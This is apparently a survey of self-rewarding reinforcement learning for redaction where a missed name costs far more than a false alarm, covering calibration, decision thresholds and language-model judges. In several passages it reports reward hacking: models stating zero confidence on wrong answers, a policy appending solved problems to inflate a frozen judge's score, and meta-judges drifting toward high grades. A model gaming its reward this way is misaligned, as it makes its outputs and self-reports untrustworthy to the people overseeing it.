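# Self-rewarding reinforcement learning when missed errors cost far more than false alarms

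## Redaction, unequal error costs and models that grade themselves

Self-rewarding reinforcement learning, or self-reward, trains a language model using grades that the model, or a copy of it, gives to the model's outputs. Other reinforcement learning of language models uses grades from people who compare answers, or from a check such as an answer key. Self-reward is cheap because it needs neither, and in privacy work another advantage is that nobody outside has to see the private text. The drawback is that an error the model misses in its own work may earn a good grade.

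How much this matters depends on how much harm an error does. In redaction, the masking of sensitive details in a document before release, the two possible errors differ enormously in harm. A victim's name left visible can wreck a life, while a black bar over a harmless word only puzzles the reader. The same is true of medical triage and intrusion detection, where sending home a patient with a heart attack or ignoring a real break-in does far more harm than an unneeded examination or an unnecessary log check.

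### What a redactor decides

*PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as redactors, defines redaction as a yes-or-no decision about each token, a word-sized piece of the text that a language model reads. A token is labelled 1 if it belongs to a stretch of personally identifying information and 0 if it does not. The redactor replaces every stretch labelled 1 with a placeholder for its type (a name, an email address, a location) and copies everything else unchanged. Anonymization by rewriting is a looser task, in which a model may rephrase the whole text until a reader can no longer infer, say, the writer's age or job.

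Redaction decisions depend on context. "Jordan" may be a person or a country, as Garza and colleagues point out. Even when it is clear what an item is, its sensitivity can vary with who holds it and why, as Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues argue in *REDACTIONBENCH* (2026): a phone number is harmless in a public directory but not in a medical record. Their benchmark of 200 annotated documents therefore separates mandatory items, which are unsafe to share in any setting, from contextual ones, which may or may not need redacting. In a study with 85 participants, people agreed with the benchmark's labels for 89.4% of the mandatory redactions and 94.1% of the safe text, but for only 47.7% of the contextual redactions. People therefore disagree about what counts as an error for much of what a redactor handles.

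### A release that went wrong

In late 2025 the US Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which required the Justice Department to publish its records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The department released most of them, more than 3 million pages, in December and January, and was supposed to mask the victims' identities first. On February 2, 2026 it said that it had withdrawn several thousand documents and other media, and it blamed "technical or human error" for the poor redactions. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) reported in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* that lawyers had told a New York judge the mistakes had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. The exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs with faces showing. One woman wrote that she had received death threats after 51 entries included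 her private banking information.

Some of the failures were mechanical. Reporters could still read names that had a line through them, and double-clicking some black bars revealed the text underneath. Other failures came from decisions about what to redact, such as when a name was masked in one document but left visible in another version of the same file.

Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general at the time, put the errors at about .001 percent of all the materials. That would be 30 pages out of 3 million, which is hard to reconcile with the withdrawal of several thousand documents. Even a correct percentage would not measure the harm, which depends on whose details the pages exposed.

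The department could take down its own copies, but a publisher cannot recall a name once others have copied it. In March a woman who says that Epstein abused her sued the government and Google. Her complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Epstein Survivor Sues US, Google Over Release of Personal Data* (2026), alleges that the unredacted documents remained on public websites after the withdrawal, and that Google's search results and its AI Mode continued to display victims' names and contact details. In November a federal judge allowed five survivors to pursue a Privacy Act claim against the department, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* (2026). The ruling did not decide the claim.

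The same release also redacted too much, but those errors were easy to fix because the department keeps the originals and can remove a black bar at any time. Members of Congress who read the unmasked files in February complained of needless redactions. One of them, Ro Khanna, thought the department had masked every woman's name, whether or not she was a victim. When his colleague Thomas Massie publicly objected to particular documents, Blanche replied that the department had restored the names of people who were not victims (Parkinson and O'Brien, 2026, *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names*). The exchange took a couple of days.

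Over-masking still does harm. Blacking out every word of the release would have protected every victim but defeated the purpose of the law. In November the House Oversight Committee faulted the department for failing to mask survivors' names, "presumably due to the speed" of the review, and also set out claims that other redactions had hidden the names of alleged co-conspirators, according to the Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026).

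It is unclear how large a role software played in these decisions. Katie Phang (2026), who is suing Blanche over the files, wrote in November that he admits in a filing that the department used AI software to redact and withhold documents. This is one litigant's account, and it doesn't show which errors, if any, came from the software, though the errors do the same harm either way.

### Names for the errors

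A **miss** is a sensitive item that the redactor leaves visible, and a **false alarm** is a harmless item that it masks. Recall is the share of sensitive items that the redactor masks, so a redactor that misses 1% of them has a recall of 99%. Precision is the share of masked items that are sensitive, so false alarms lower it.

Neither measure accounts for what an error costs. That requires the **cost ratio**, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. Data alone can't determine this ratio, because someone has to decide how many needlessly masked words are as bad as one exposed name. The answer will differ between the minutes of a sports club and the files of a sex-trafficking investigation.

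### Policy, reward and judge

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained to produce outputs is called the **policy**. Each output receives a number, the **reward**, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A model that assigns rewards is called a **judge**. In self-rewarding training, the judge is the policy itself or an earlier copy of it, though some versions use the policy's confidence in an answer to set the reward instead. A **frozen judge** is a copy of the policy that grades the policy's outputs during training while its own weights stay fixed.

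*GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) builds a text anonymizer on this plan. It first teaches one small language model three jobs: rewriting a text to hide personal attributes, guessing those attributes from a text as an attacker would, and rating how much of the meaning a rewrite preserves. It then freezes a copy of the model, which attacks and rates each rewrite during reinforcement learning. The reward is high when the attack yields few confident guesses and the meaning survives. No person checks at this stage whether high-reward rewrites are really private.

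Their training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows.

1. The policy produces a group of G outputs for the same input, for instance several redactions of one letter.
2. The judge gives each output a reward, R_1 to R_G.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, which expresses how far the output stands above or below the rest of its group:

   A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

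4. Every token of output i receives the same advantage A_i. The update makes the tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.
5. Two brakes limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability more than a small fraction away from its old value in any one update. A penalty also grows as the policy drifts from a fixed reference model; its measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text.

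Suppose the judge gives rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to four redactions of a letter. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the advantages are roughly +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training reinforces the first two redactions and discourages the other two, the last one most strongly.

Older methods such as proximal policy optimization train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which avoids the extra network but makes every grade relative to the group. Rewards of 0.09, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 would produce the same advantages as the ones above, so the algorithm will reinforce the best output in a bad group as strongly as the best in a good one. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from that input. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh ran into this problem when they rewarded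 only the number of attributes hidden. Rewrites often tied, and they had to add the attacker's confidence to the reward to tell them apart.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains on pairs of outputs for the same input, making the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs usually exist before training starts. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh object that the model therefore learns to imitate past choices and gets no grade on the outputs it produces during training.

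### Two levels of error

When training uses a judge, the policy can make mistakes about the text, and the judge can make mistakes about the policy's output.

| Who errs | Something bad gets through | Something good gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, deciding about the text | **Miss**: a sensitive item stays visible. Usual name: false negative | **False alarm**: a harmless item disappears under a mask. Usual name: false positive |
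| Judge, deciding about the policy's output | **Wrongful pass**: the judge accepts a bad redaction. Usual name: false positive | **Wrongful rejection**: the judge rejects a good redaction. Usual name: false negative |

"False positive" refers to opposite errors for a redactor and a judge, which can mislead readers of the literature. For a redactor, a "positive" is a sensitive item that it has found. Brynjólfsson and colleagues use the word in this sense, so their false positives are stretches of text that the redactor should have left alone. For a judge, a "positive" is an output that passes, so a false positive is a leaking document that it should have rejected. A paper that reports fewer false positives may therefore be describing less unnecessary redaction or fewer missed leaks. The second is a much more important improvement when misses do far more harm than false alarms.

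A policy also makes a decision about every item, whereas a judge may give one grade to a whole document with hundreds of items. The two can be connected by the **detection rate**, the share of the policy's misses that the judge notices. If a policy leaves 100 names visible and the judge notices 60, the detection rate is 60%, and the other 40 names don't affect the grade. Ideally those 40 would be a random sample of the misses, but this is doubtful with self-reward because a model that takes "Jordan" for a country while redacting may well do so again while grading.

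### A batch of 100,000 items

In an invented example, a batch of documents holds 10,000 sensitive items and 90,000 harmless ones. The example assumes that everyone agrees which are which, which is generous given the disagreement over contextual items. A miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1. Redactor A misses 1% of the sensitive items and masks 2% of the harmless ones. Redactor B is more cautious, missing 0.2% of the sensitive items and masking 8% of the harmless ones.

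| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redactor A | 100 | 1,800 | 11,800 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 84.6% |
| Redactor B | 20 | 7,200 | 9,200 | 92.8% | 99.8% | 58.1% |
| Mask everything | 0 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

B makes almost four times as many errors as A, but its total error cost is 2,600 lower. Accuracy, the share of all items that a redactor treats correctly, wrongly ranks A above B because it weights every error equally.

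More refined scores can go wrong in the same way. The R-Score of Brynjólfsson and colleagues divides the number of mandatory items covered by the number of mandatory items plus penalties for wrong masking. If each false alarm in the batch counts as one penalty, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.58. This is reasonable for a general benchmark, which has to serve users with many different cost ratios, but a developer with a cost ratio of 100 who relied on the score would choose the redactor with the higher total error cost.

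Measuring only recall doesn't solve the problem. Brynjólfsson and colleagues criticise an existing measure, SPriV, which counts the proportion of sensitive tokens masked and ignores false positives. Masking everything would get the best possible SPriV score, even though its error cost is nearly ten times that of B.

Whether B is better than A also depends on the cost ratio. Moving from A to B prevents 80 misses and adds 5,400 false alarms, or 67.5 false alarms for each miss prevented. B is therefore the better redactor at a cost ratio of 100, but A would be better at 50. Masking everything would prevent the last 20 misses but add 4,140 false alarms for each, which would make sense only if the ratio were above 4,140. At a ratio of 100, a redactor should keep lowering the level of suspicion at which it masks an item as long as each further miss prevented adds fewer than 100 false alarms.

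## Calibration and the decision threshold when a miss costs more

### The masking threshold

The threshold for flagging an item as sensitive comes from comparing the expected cost of flagging it with the expected cost of letting it pass. Let p be the probability that the item is sensitive, and let a false alarm cost 1, a miss cost r (the cost ratio), and a correct decision cost nothing.

- Masking is an error only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is 1 − p.
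- Leaving the item visible is an error only if it is sensitive, so its expected cost is p × r.

Masking is at least as cheap as leaving when 1 − p ≤ p × r, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 / (1 + r)

This is a special case of the rule that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision between two options, including those where correct decisions also have costs. The rule can require treating an item as sensitive when it is almost certainly harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

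| Cost ratio | Mask if the probability is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

At a ratio of 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099. On average, one of every 101 items with this probability is sensitive, so flagging them all produces 100 false alarms for each miss prevented, which is the break-even point given earlier.

The ratio can differ between items. Elkan points out that costs can vary between cases; for example, the loss on a fraudulent card payment depends on the amount. A developer might set a ratio of 1,000 for a victim's full name and 20 for her employer's name, which gives thresholds of 0.1% and 4.8%.

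When Elkan was writing, many developers handled unequal costs by changing the mix of training examples, such as by duplicating rare ones. He argued that this had little effect on the standard learning methods he examined. He advised training on the data as they come, estimating probabilities, and using them to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, an approach that depends on the probabilities being accurate.

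### Calibration near zero

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 3% of the items it rates at 3% are sensitive. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that, for a single decision threshold, it is enough for cases to have a true probability on the same side of the threshold as their score. A redactor with a cost ratio of 100 can confuse 60% with 90% because it masks the item either way, but confusing 3% with 0.1% changes its decision because the threshold is about 1%.

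Suppose an overconfident model's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are always twice what they should be. An item that is truly sensitive 3% of the time has log-odds of about −3.48. The model doubles this to −6.95, a probability of about 0.1%. The item should be masked, since 3% is well above the 0.99% threshold, but the model leaves it visible. Over 1,000 such items, this produces 30 misses at a total cost of 3,000, while masking them all would have cost 970.

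With equal error costs, this distortion would be harmless because the threshold would be 50%, where the log-odds are zero and doubling them changes nothing. At a cost ratio of 100, however, the model masks an item only if its true probability is at least 9.1%, which is the threshold a perfectly calibrated redactor would use at a ratio of 10.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can hide the problem. It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the actual frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of items in it. If 5,000 items in a batch of 100,000 are of the 3% kind, their gap of 2.9 percentage points adds only about 0.0015 to the error, because they make up a twentieth of the batch. Yet leaving those 5,000 items visible costs 15,000, and masking them costs 4,850.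 The difference is larger than the entire error cost of Redactor B in the earlier example. Coarse bins can hide even more. With ten bins of equal width, the lowest runs from 0 to 10%, and overstated and understated probabilities inside it can cancel out.

Measures of ranking don't reveal the problem either. The most common, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a model scores a random sensitive item above a random harmless one. Doubling the log-odds doesn't change the order of the items, so it doesn't change the AUC. Flores and colleagues object to AUC because it measures how a score would perform if it were ideally calibrated.

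The threshold can still be corrected if the model ranks items correctly. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers usually give probabilities that are too extreme but tend to rank items correctly, and suggests finding by experiment which reported value corresponds to the intended threshold. For the overconfident redactor, that value would be about 0.01%. But the experiment needs correctly labelled items, and few items near zero are sensitive. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 100 items contains no sensitive items more than a third of the time. A sample of 1,000 would contain ten on average, but could easily contain five or fifteen. Methods that attach a statistical guarantee to a threshold also need outside labels.

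### Labels that omit misses

Labels for calibration often come from earlier decisions by people or software, which also miss some sensitive items. Suppose 1.5% of items of a certain kind are sensitive, but the labellers missed four in ten of those. Only 0.9% of the items would then be labelled sensitive. A model calibrated on these labels will give each such item a probability of 0.9%, which is under the threshold, and leave them all visible. It would still appear perfectly calibrated when tested on more labels from the same source.

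In *LWCAL*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how well calibration survives errors of this sort, using conventional classifiers on nine tabular datasets rather than language models. Their method gives a calibration example less weight when its label contradicts the classifier's own probability. Where label errors struck both classes equally, the method cut calibration error from 0.191 to 0.080 and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, from 0.448 to 0.367. Where the errors mostly turned positives into negatives, as overlooked names do, calibration error still fell, from 0.185 to 0.146, but log loss rose from 0.428 to 0.450, which was worse than leaving the classifier alone. They attribute this to the labels understating how common positives were. A more cautious variant, which falls back towards the original scores when labels and classifier disagree too often, brought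 log loss down to 0.410.

The weighting itself is a concern for redaction. If a model gives a name a 0.1% chance of being sensitive and the label correctly marks it as sensitive, the method treats the label as a likely error and discounts the evidence that would correct the model. In the LWCAL experiments, calibration on the rarer class improved on average, but that class made up at least 22% of every dataset, far above 1%.

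### Whether language models apply stated costs

A developer could tell the model that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm instead of calculating a decision threshold. Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether models act on such statements.

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) 200 cases from fields such as medicine and finance. They first asked for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, without mentioning any decision. Then they presented the same evidence with the costs of the two errors, and asked for both a probability and an action. This separates two failures that look alike in the final answer. A model may change its belief because the stakes changed, or it may keep its belief and choose an action that doesn't follow from it.

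When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Introducing the costs also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. A shift that large makes a decision unreliable when it depends on whether a probability is above or below 1%. Reasoning step by step helped the larger models considerably, reducing contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for three of the six.

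Yamin and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning the models on worked examples that kept the model's original belief and calculated the lowest-cost action from it. Three of the models then misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs came in a format familiar from training, but new formats remained harder. The models also had to learn to notice when a cost was missing. Before training, when answering directly, they correctly identified which costs they had been given in only 11% to 43% of cases. This skill matters for an instruction such as "remove all personal information", which states no costs.

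*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on classifying 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, with cost ratios from 1:20 to 20:1 and three wordings of the cost statement. Raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push answers towards "high", and raising the cost of a false alarm in the same way should push them towards "low". Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved correctly in both directions. Both were larger models given the original wording, and both models failed when it was paraphrased. Under one paraphrase, Qwen-2.5-32B moved towards "low" as the cost of a miss rose.

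Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could recover a patient's risk about as well as conventional machine learning does from the raw data. They could also identify which error was worse according to the prompt. The models therefore had both pieces of information but mostly failed to combine them.

Neither study shows that the strongest current models would fail. Liu, Ding and colleagues used models from 2024 that had to answer in one step, and Yamin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which frontier models were fairly coherent. Small models still matter for redaction because confidential files may have to stay on an organisation's own computers. Neither study tested a ratio above 20, so their results don't cover a ratio of 100.

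It is safer to ask the model for a probability without mentioning costs, and to apply the threshold in ordinary software. This avoids both failures that Yamin and colleagues measured, but it can't correct a bad probability. Their training can't either, because it teaches a model to act consistently on its existing probability estimates. If a model gives a victim's name a 0.1% probability of needing to be hidden, it will leave the name visible even when it correctly applies a cost ratio of 100.

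### Recalibrating a judge

A judge's probabilities also matter if a system uses them to decide which outputs to accept. The standard remedy for poorly calibrated probabilities is to fit a curve that maps the judge's raw scores to observed frequencies. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) examined what happens when a curve fitted on one kind of task is used on another. They collected scores from 13 language-model judges in eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation.

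In one test, a system accepted an answer if the judge gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct, and otherwise abstained at a cost of 0.5. Recalibrating eight small judges on the other domains raised the average decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728, because the recalibration curve pushed many scores below 50% and the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%. The test didn't involve unequal error costs, but at any threshold, recalibration can improve probabilities on average and still move cases to the wrong side of the threshold.

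Afrin and Shihab also used the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), for which lower is better. Borrowing a calibration curve from another domain was no safer with better judges. Among four newer judges, it worsened the score in 55% of transfers, and it also did harm on average to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model tested.

Labels from the new domain were much more useful. With only 16 of them, a one-parameter correction of the eight small judges worsened the Brier score in 9% of transfers, compared with 34% for the borrowed curve. Sixteen labels can correct broad errors in confidence, but they would provide little information about a threshold of 1%, because at a true rate of 1%, a sample of 16 items contains no sensitive item about 85% of the time. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee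 calibration in a new domain from unlabelled data there. This limit applies to a model that grades its own work on an unfamiliar type of document, since it has only unlabelled data.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

Calibration can also be part of the training itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward works against it. Suppose a model labels the 3% item "sensitive" with probability q and "harmless" otherwise, and earns 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

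0.03q + 0.97(1 − q) = 0.97 − 0.94q

which is highest at q = 0. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty that the item is harmless. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the general point that such a reward aims at accuracy, so one should expect an overconfident model.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Beyond Binary Rewards* and proposed a remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model had to state its confidence along with its answer. They tested it on the same kind of question and on six other datasets.

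| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error on the trained task, probably because the model was right more often, so its high confidence was more justified. But that confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones any better than chance. On the other tasks, calibration became worse than before training. RLCR did far better on both counts and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the trained task.

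The RLCR reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is now the stated confidence in the answer. The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. For the 3% item, the model answers "harmless", which is correct 97% of the time, and its expected reward is highest at q = 0.97. A system with a cost ratio of 100 should then mask the item, because the remaining 3% is above the threshold. It has to work from the confidence, since the answer on its own would leave the item visible.

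With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can arise on practical datasets when the reward permits it. The first term in RLCR removes this incentive. When a model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p², so the answer most likely to be correct earns the highest expected reward.

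However, RLCR has a weakness when used for redaction. Misstating a probability adds the square of the error to the expected penalty, wherever the error lies on the scale. Reporting 0.1% for an item with a 3% chance of needing redaction adds about 0.0008, the same as reporting 52.9% for an item with a 50% chance. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the model should redact anything above about 1%. The first error exposes names because it moves items below that threshold, while the second doesn't affect what gets redacted.

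Other proper scoring rules distribute the penalty differently. Each amounts to a mixture of cost-weighted errors at different thresholds, and Flores and colleagues build on this result by choosing a mixture that covers the range of costs that matters in a clinic. Tan and colleagues similarly build training rewards from a weighting of thresholds. The developer of a redactor could put most of the weight near a 1% chance that an item is sensitive. Tan and colleagues also describe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. These would suit redaction, where doubt about whether an item is harmless leads to masking.

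All of these rewards depend on c, which records whether the answer was correct. In self-reward, the judge supplies c. Damani and colleagues, however, prove their guarantee for a c that records agreement with the true answer, and in their experiments they compared outputs with known answers. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains diagnostic agents with a reward that treats confidence as a bet on the answer, and the same condition applies to that reward.

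None of these experiments tested what happens then, but it follows from the mathematics. Suppose that, among items with a 3% chance of being sensitive, the judge recognises only one in five of the sensitive ones and never objects to leaving a harmless one visible. It will approve the answer "harmless" 99.4% of the time. The model then earns the most by stating 99.4% confidence, which implies a 0.6% chance that the item is sensitive. This is below the threshold, so the item stays visible. The scoring rule has worked properly, but it has calibrated the model to the judge's verdicts instead of to the truth. In this example, the model makes the wrong decision whenever the judge recognises fewer than about 33% of the sensitive items.

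The outcome is worse if the judge is the current policy and picks whichever label it rates more likely. Even if it correctly estimates a 3% chance that the item is harmful, it would label the item harmless every time, and the reward would then train the model to be certain of that label.

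## How a model is trained on its own grades

The harm a judge's errors do depends on how training uses its verdicts. In most versions of self-reward, the model repeatedly writes outputs, grades them and trains on the grades. These versions differ mainly in what counts as a grade.

### The original loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace the usual reward model, which learns from human preferences and then stays fixed, with a judge that could improve during training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the example grades, but the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers as human raters had, so the loop started from human judgments. Each round then had five steps.

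1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The current model writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model grades every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average becomes the answer's reward.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest rewards form a preference pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model writes and grades the answers in the next round.

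The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second produced 6,942. Versions that use GRPO don't create pairs; they convert the grades into advantages and update the model immediately.

The grading prompt adds one point for each of five merits: relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs when given this prompt, but on only 26.6% when given another five-point prompt that described levels of quality. None of the five merits concerns harm or how serious an error is, so a redacted letter with one name left visible could still be relevant, thorough and clear, and earn most of the points.

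Yuan and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions for which GPT-4 chooses between a model's answer and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was 9.94% after the initial fine-tuning, 15.38% after one round of self-reward and 20.44% after two. The answers more than doubled in length, which they acknowledge may explain part of the gain. They ran no safety evaluation.

The judge also improved, mostly through grading examples that came from people. These examples raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-reward added only three more points. Its top grades remained unreliable, and human raters had ranked first only 43.2% of the answers that the final judge gave 5 out of 5.

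### Grading the grades

The loop trains the model to answer but gives it no direct practice at judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds that practice by giving the same model a third role, the meta-judge. The model writes seven answers to each instruction and grades each one 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the meta-judge compares the written judgments in pairs and picks the more accurate one. DPO then trains the model on preferred judgments as well as preferred answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest of the answers with similarly high grades as the preferred one.

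Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%. The original loop, given the same rule about length, reached 35.5%. The lead was smaller on Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, at 29.1% against 27.3%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

The meta-judge also developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 within two rounds. This bias would be dangerous in redaction, where a judgment that reports a leak will normally give the lower score, because it would train the judge to stop reporting leaks.

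### Other sources of reward

A model can also compare its outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes four answers, which make six pairs, and judges each pair four times, swapping the order in half of the judgments. An answer's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins, with adjustments for length. Each judgment also receives a reward, +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking and −1 if it contradicts it. GRPO trains answering and judging together, so the judge changes with the policy at every update.

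Rewarding the judge for consistency raised the length-controlled win rate from 54.5% to 59.9%. But it can also discourage the judge from detecting rare errors. Suppose one of two redactions exposes a name, and only one judgment in four identifies the leak. If the other judgments favor that redaction for its readability and it ends up ranked higher, the judgment that identified the leak receives a reward of −1.

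In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a single model as both "player" and "referee" on a mixture of three kinds of task. Reasoning problems have answers that software can check. In preference tasks, the model scores several answers and is rewarded according to how well its ranking matches a known one. For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers, and its own scores for them are the rewards. These self-graded instructions enter only after 100 steps on the other two kinds, so that the referee has some training before its scores count. Here too the judge is the current policy, but outside labels keep correcting it.

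Other methods need no written judgment. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) classifies them by whether the reward comes from agreement among outputs or from the model's certainty.

*TTRL* (2025) bases rewards on agreement among the model's own answers. The model answers a question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This requires answers that software can compare, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. Redaction would qualify because each token gets one of two labels.

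Certainty rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far this distribution is from uniform and averages the result over the whole output to get a score called self-certainty. He and colleagues list other versions that use the entropy of the distribution, the probability of the whole output, or the gap between the two most likely tokens.

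Agreement rewards change with the policy, because the votes come from its latest outputs. Certainty can be measured with either the current policy or a frozen copy, and Zhao and colleagues compared the two. Around the 100th update, the policy trained against the frozen copy learned to raise its reward by appending an already solved problem to its answers, and its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the certainty came from the current policy.

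A frozen judge can also become too weak to separate good outputs from better ones. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps training the judge, a separate reward model, on pairs of answers whose ranking doesn't depend on the judge's own scores. Some pairs compare an answer the model assembled from easier subtasks with one it wrote in one go. The method beat rival self-training systems by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without them, and it kept improving for at least ten rounds. A judge that learns from its own verdicts has no such independent ranking to learn from, as the rising grades in Meta-Rewarding illustrate.

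### How much self-reward helps

| Reward | Starting model and test | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades from the current model (Self-Rewarding) | Llama 2 70B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 20.4% | – |
| Grades from a judge that also trains (Meta-Rewarding) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.9% | 39.4% | 35.5% with Self-Rewarding |
| Pairwise self-comparison (SERL) | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 52.4% | 59.9% | 54.7% with Meta-Rewarding |
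| Player and referee together (URPO) | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 42.2 with a separate reward model |
| Agreement | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% with true answers |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% with true answers |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B, LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% with true answers |

The last three rows are the strongest evidence for self-reward, because the tests have checkable answers and the comparison is with training on an answer key. Zhao and colleagues trained all three versions on the same 7,500 mathematics problems. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, training on agreement did as well as training on the answer key, and training on self-certainty came close. Training on self-certainty also made the model better at writing programs, which training on the answer key didn't. A study by He and colleagues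 also found that training on agreement initially matched or beat training on true answers on three mathematics benchmarks, although accuracy later fell.

The evidence from open-ended tasks is weaker because language models chose the winners in most of these comparisons. It also suggests that outside labels contributed much of the benefit. When Ou and colleagues reran the original Self-Rewarding loop on Qwen3-8B without the initial human examples, the model's win rate was 51.3%, slightly lower than before training. But SERL gained 7.5 points without initial human examples, so self-reward can work without them, at least by this measure.

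The URPO results separate the two contributions more clearly. Adding self-graded instructions to the other tasks raised the AlpacaEval score from 31.4 to 44.8, though these were also the only open-ended instructions in the mixture. Lu and colleagues report that the referee scored 85.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better answer, compared with 83.6 for a separately trained reward model. That referee was trained only on preference labels and reasoning problems, without self-graded tasks. A version trained with self-graded tasks but no preference labels scored 62.4 overall and 61.4 on the safety questions, where the untrained model scored 65.8.

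### A theoretical guarantee

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for these gains. In its model of the loop, the reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it. The policy writes n pairs of outputs per round, and a DPO-style update trains it on the differences in reward.

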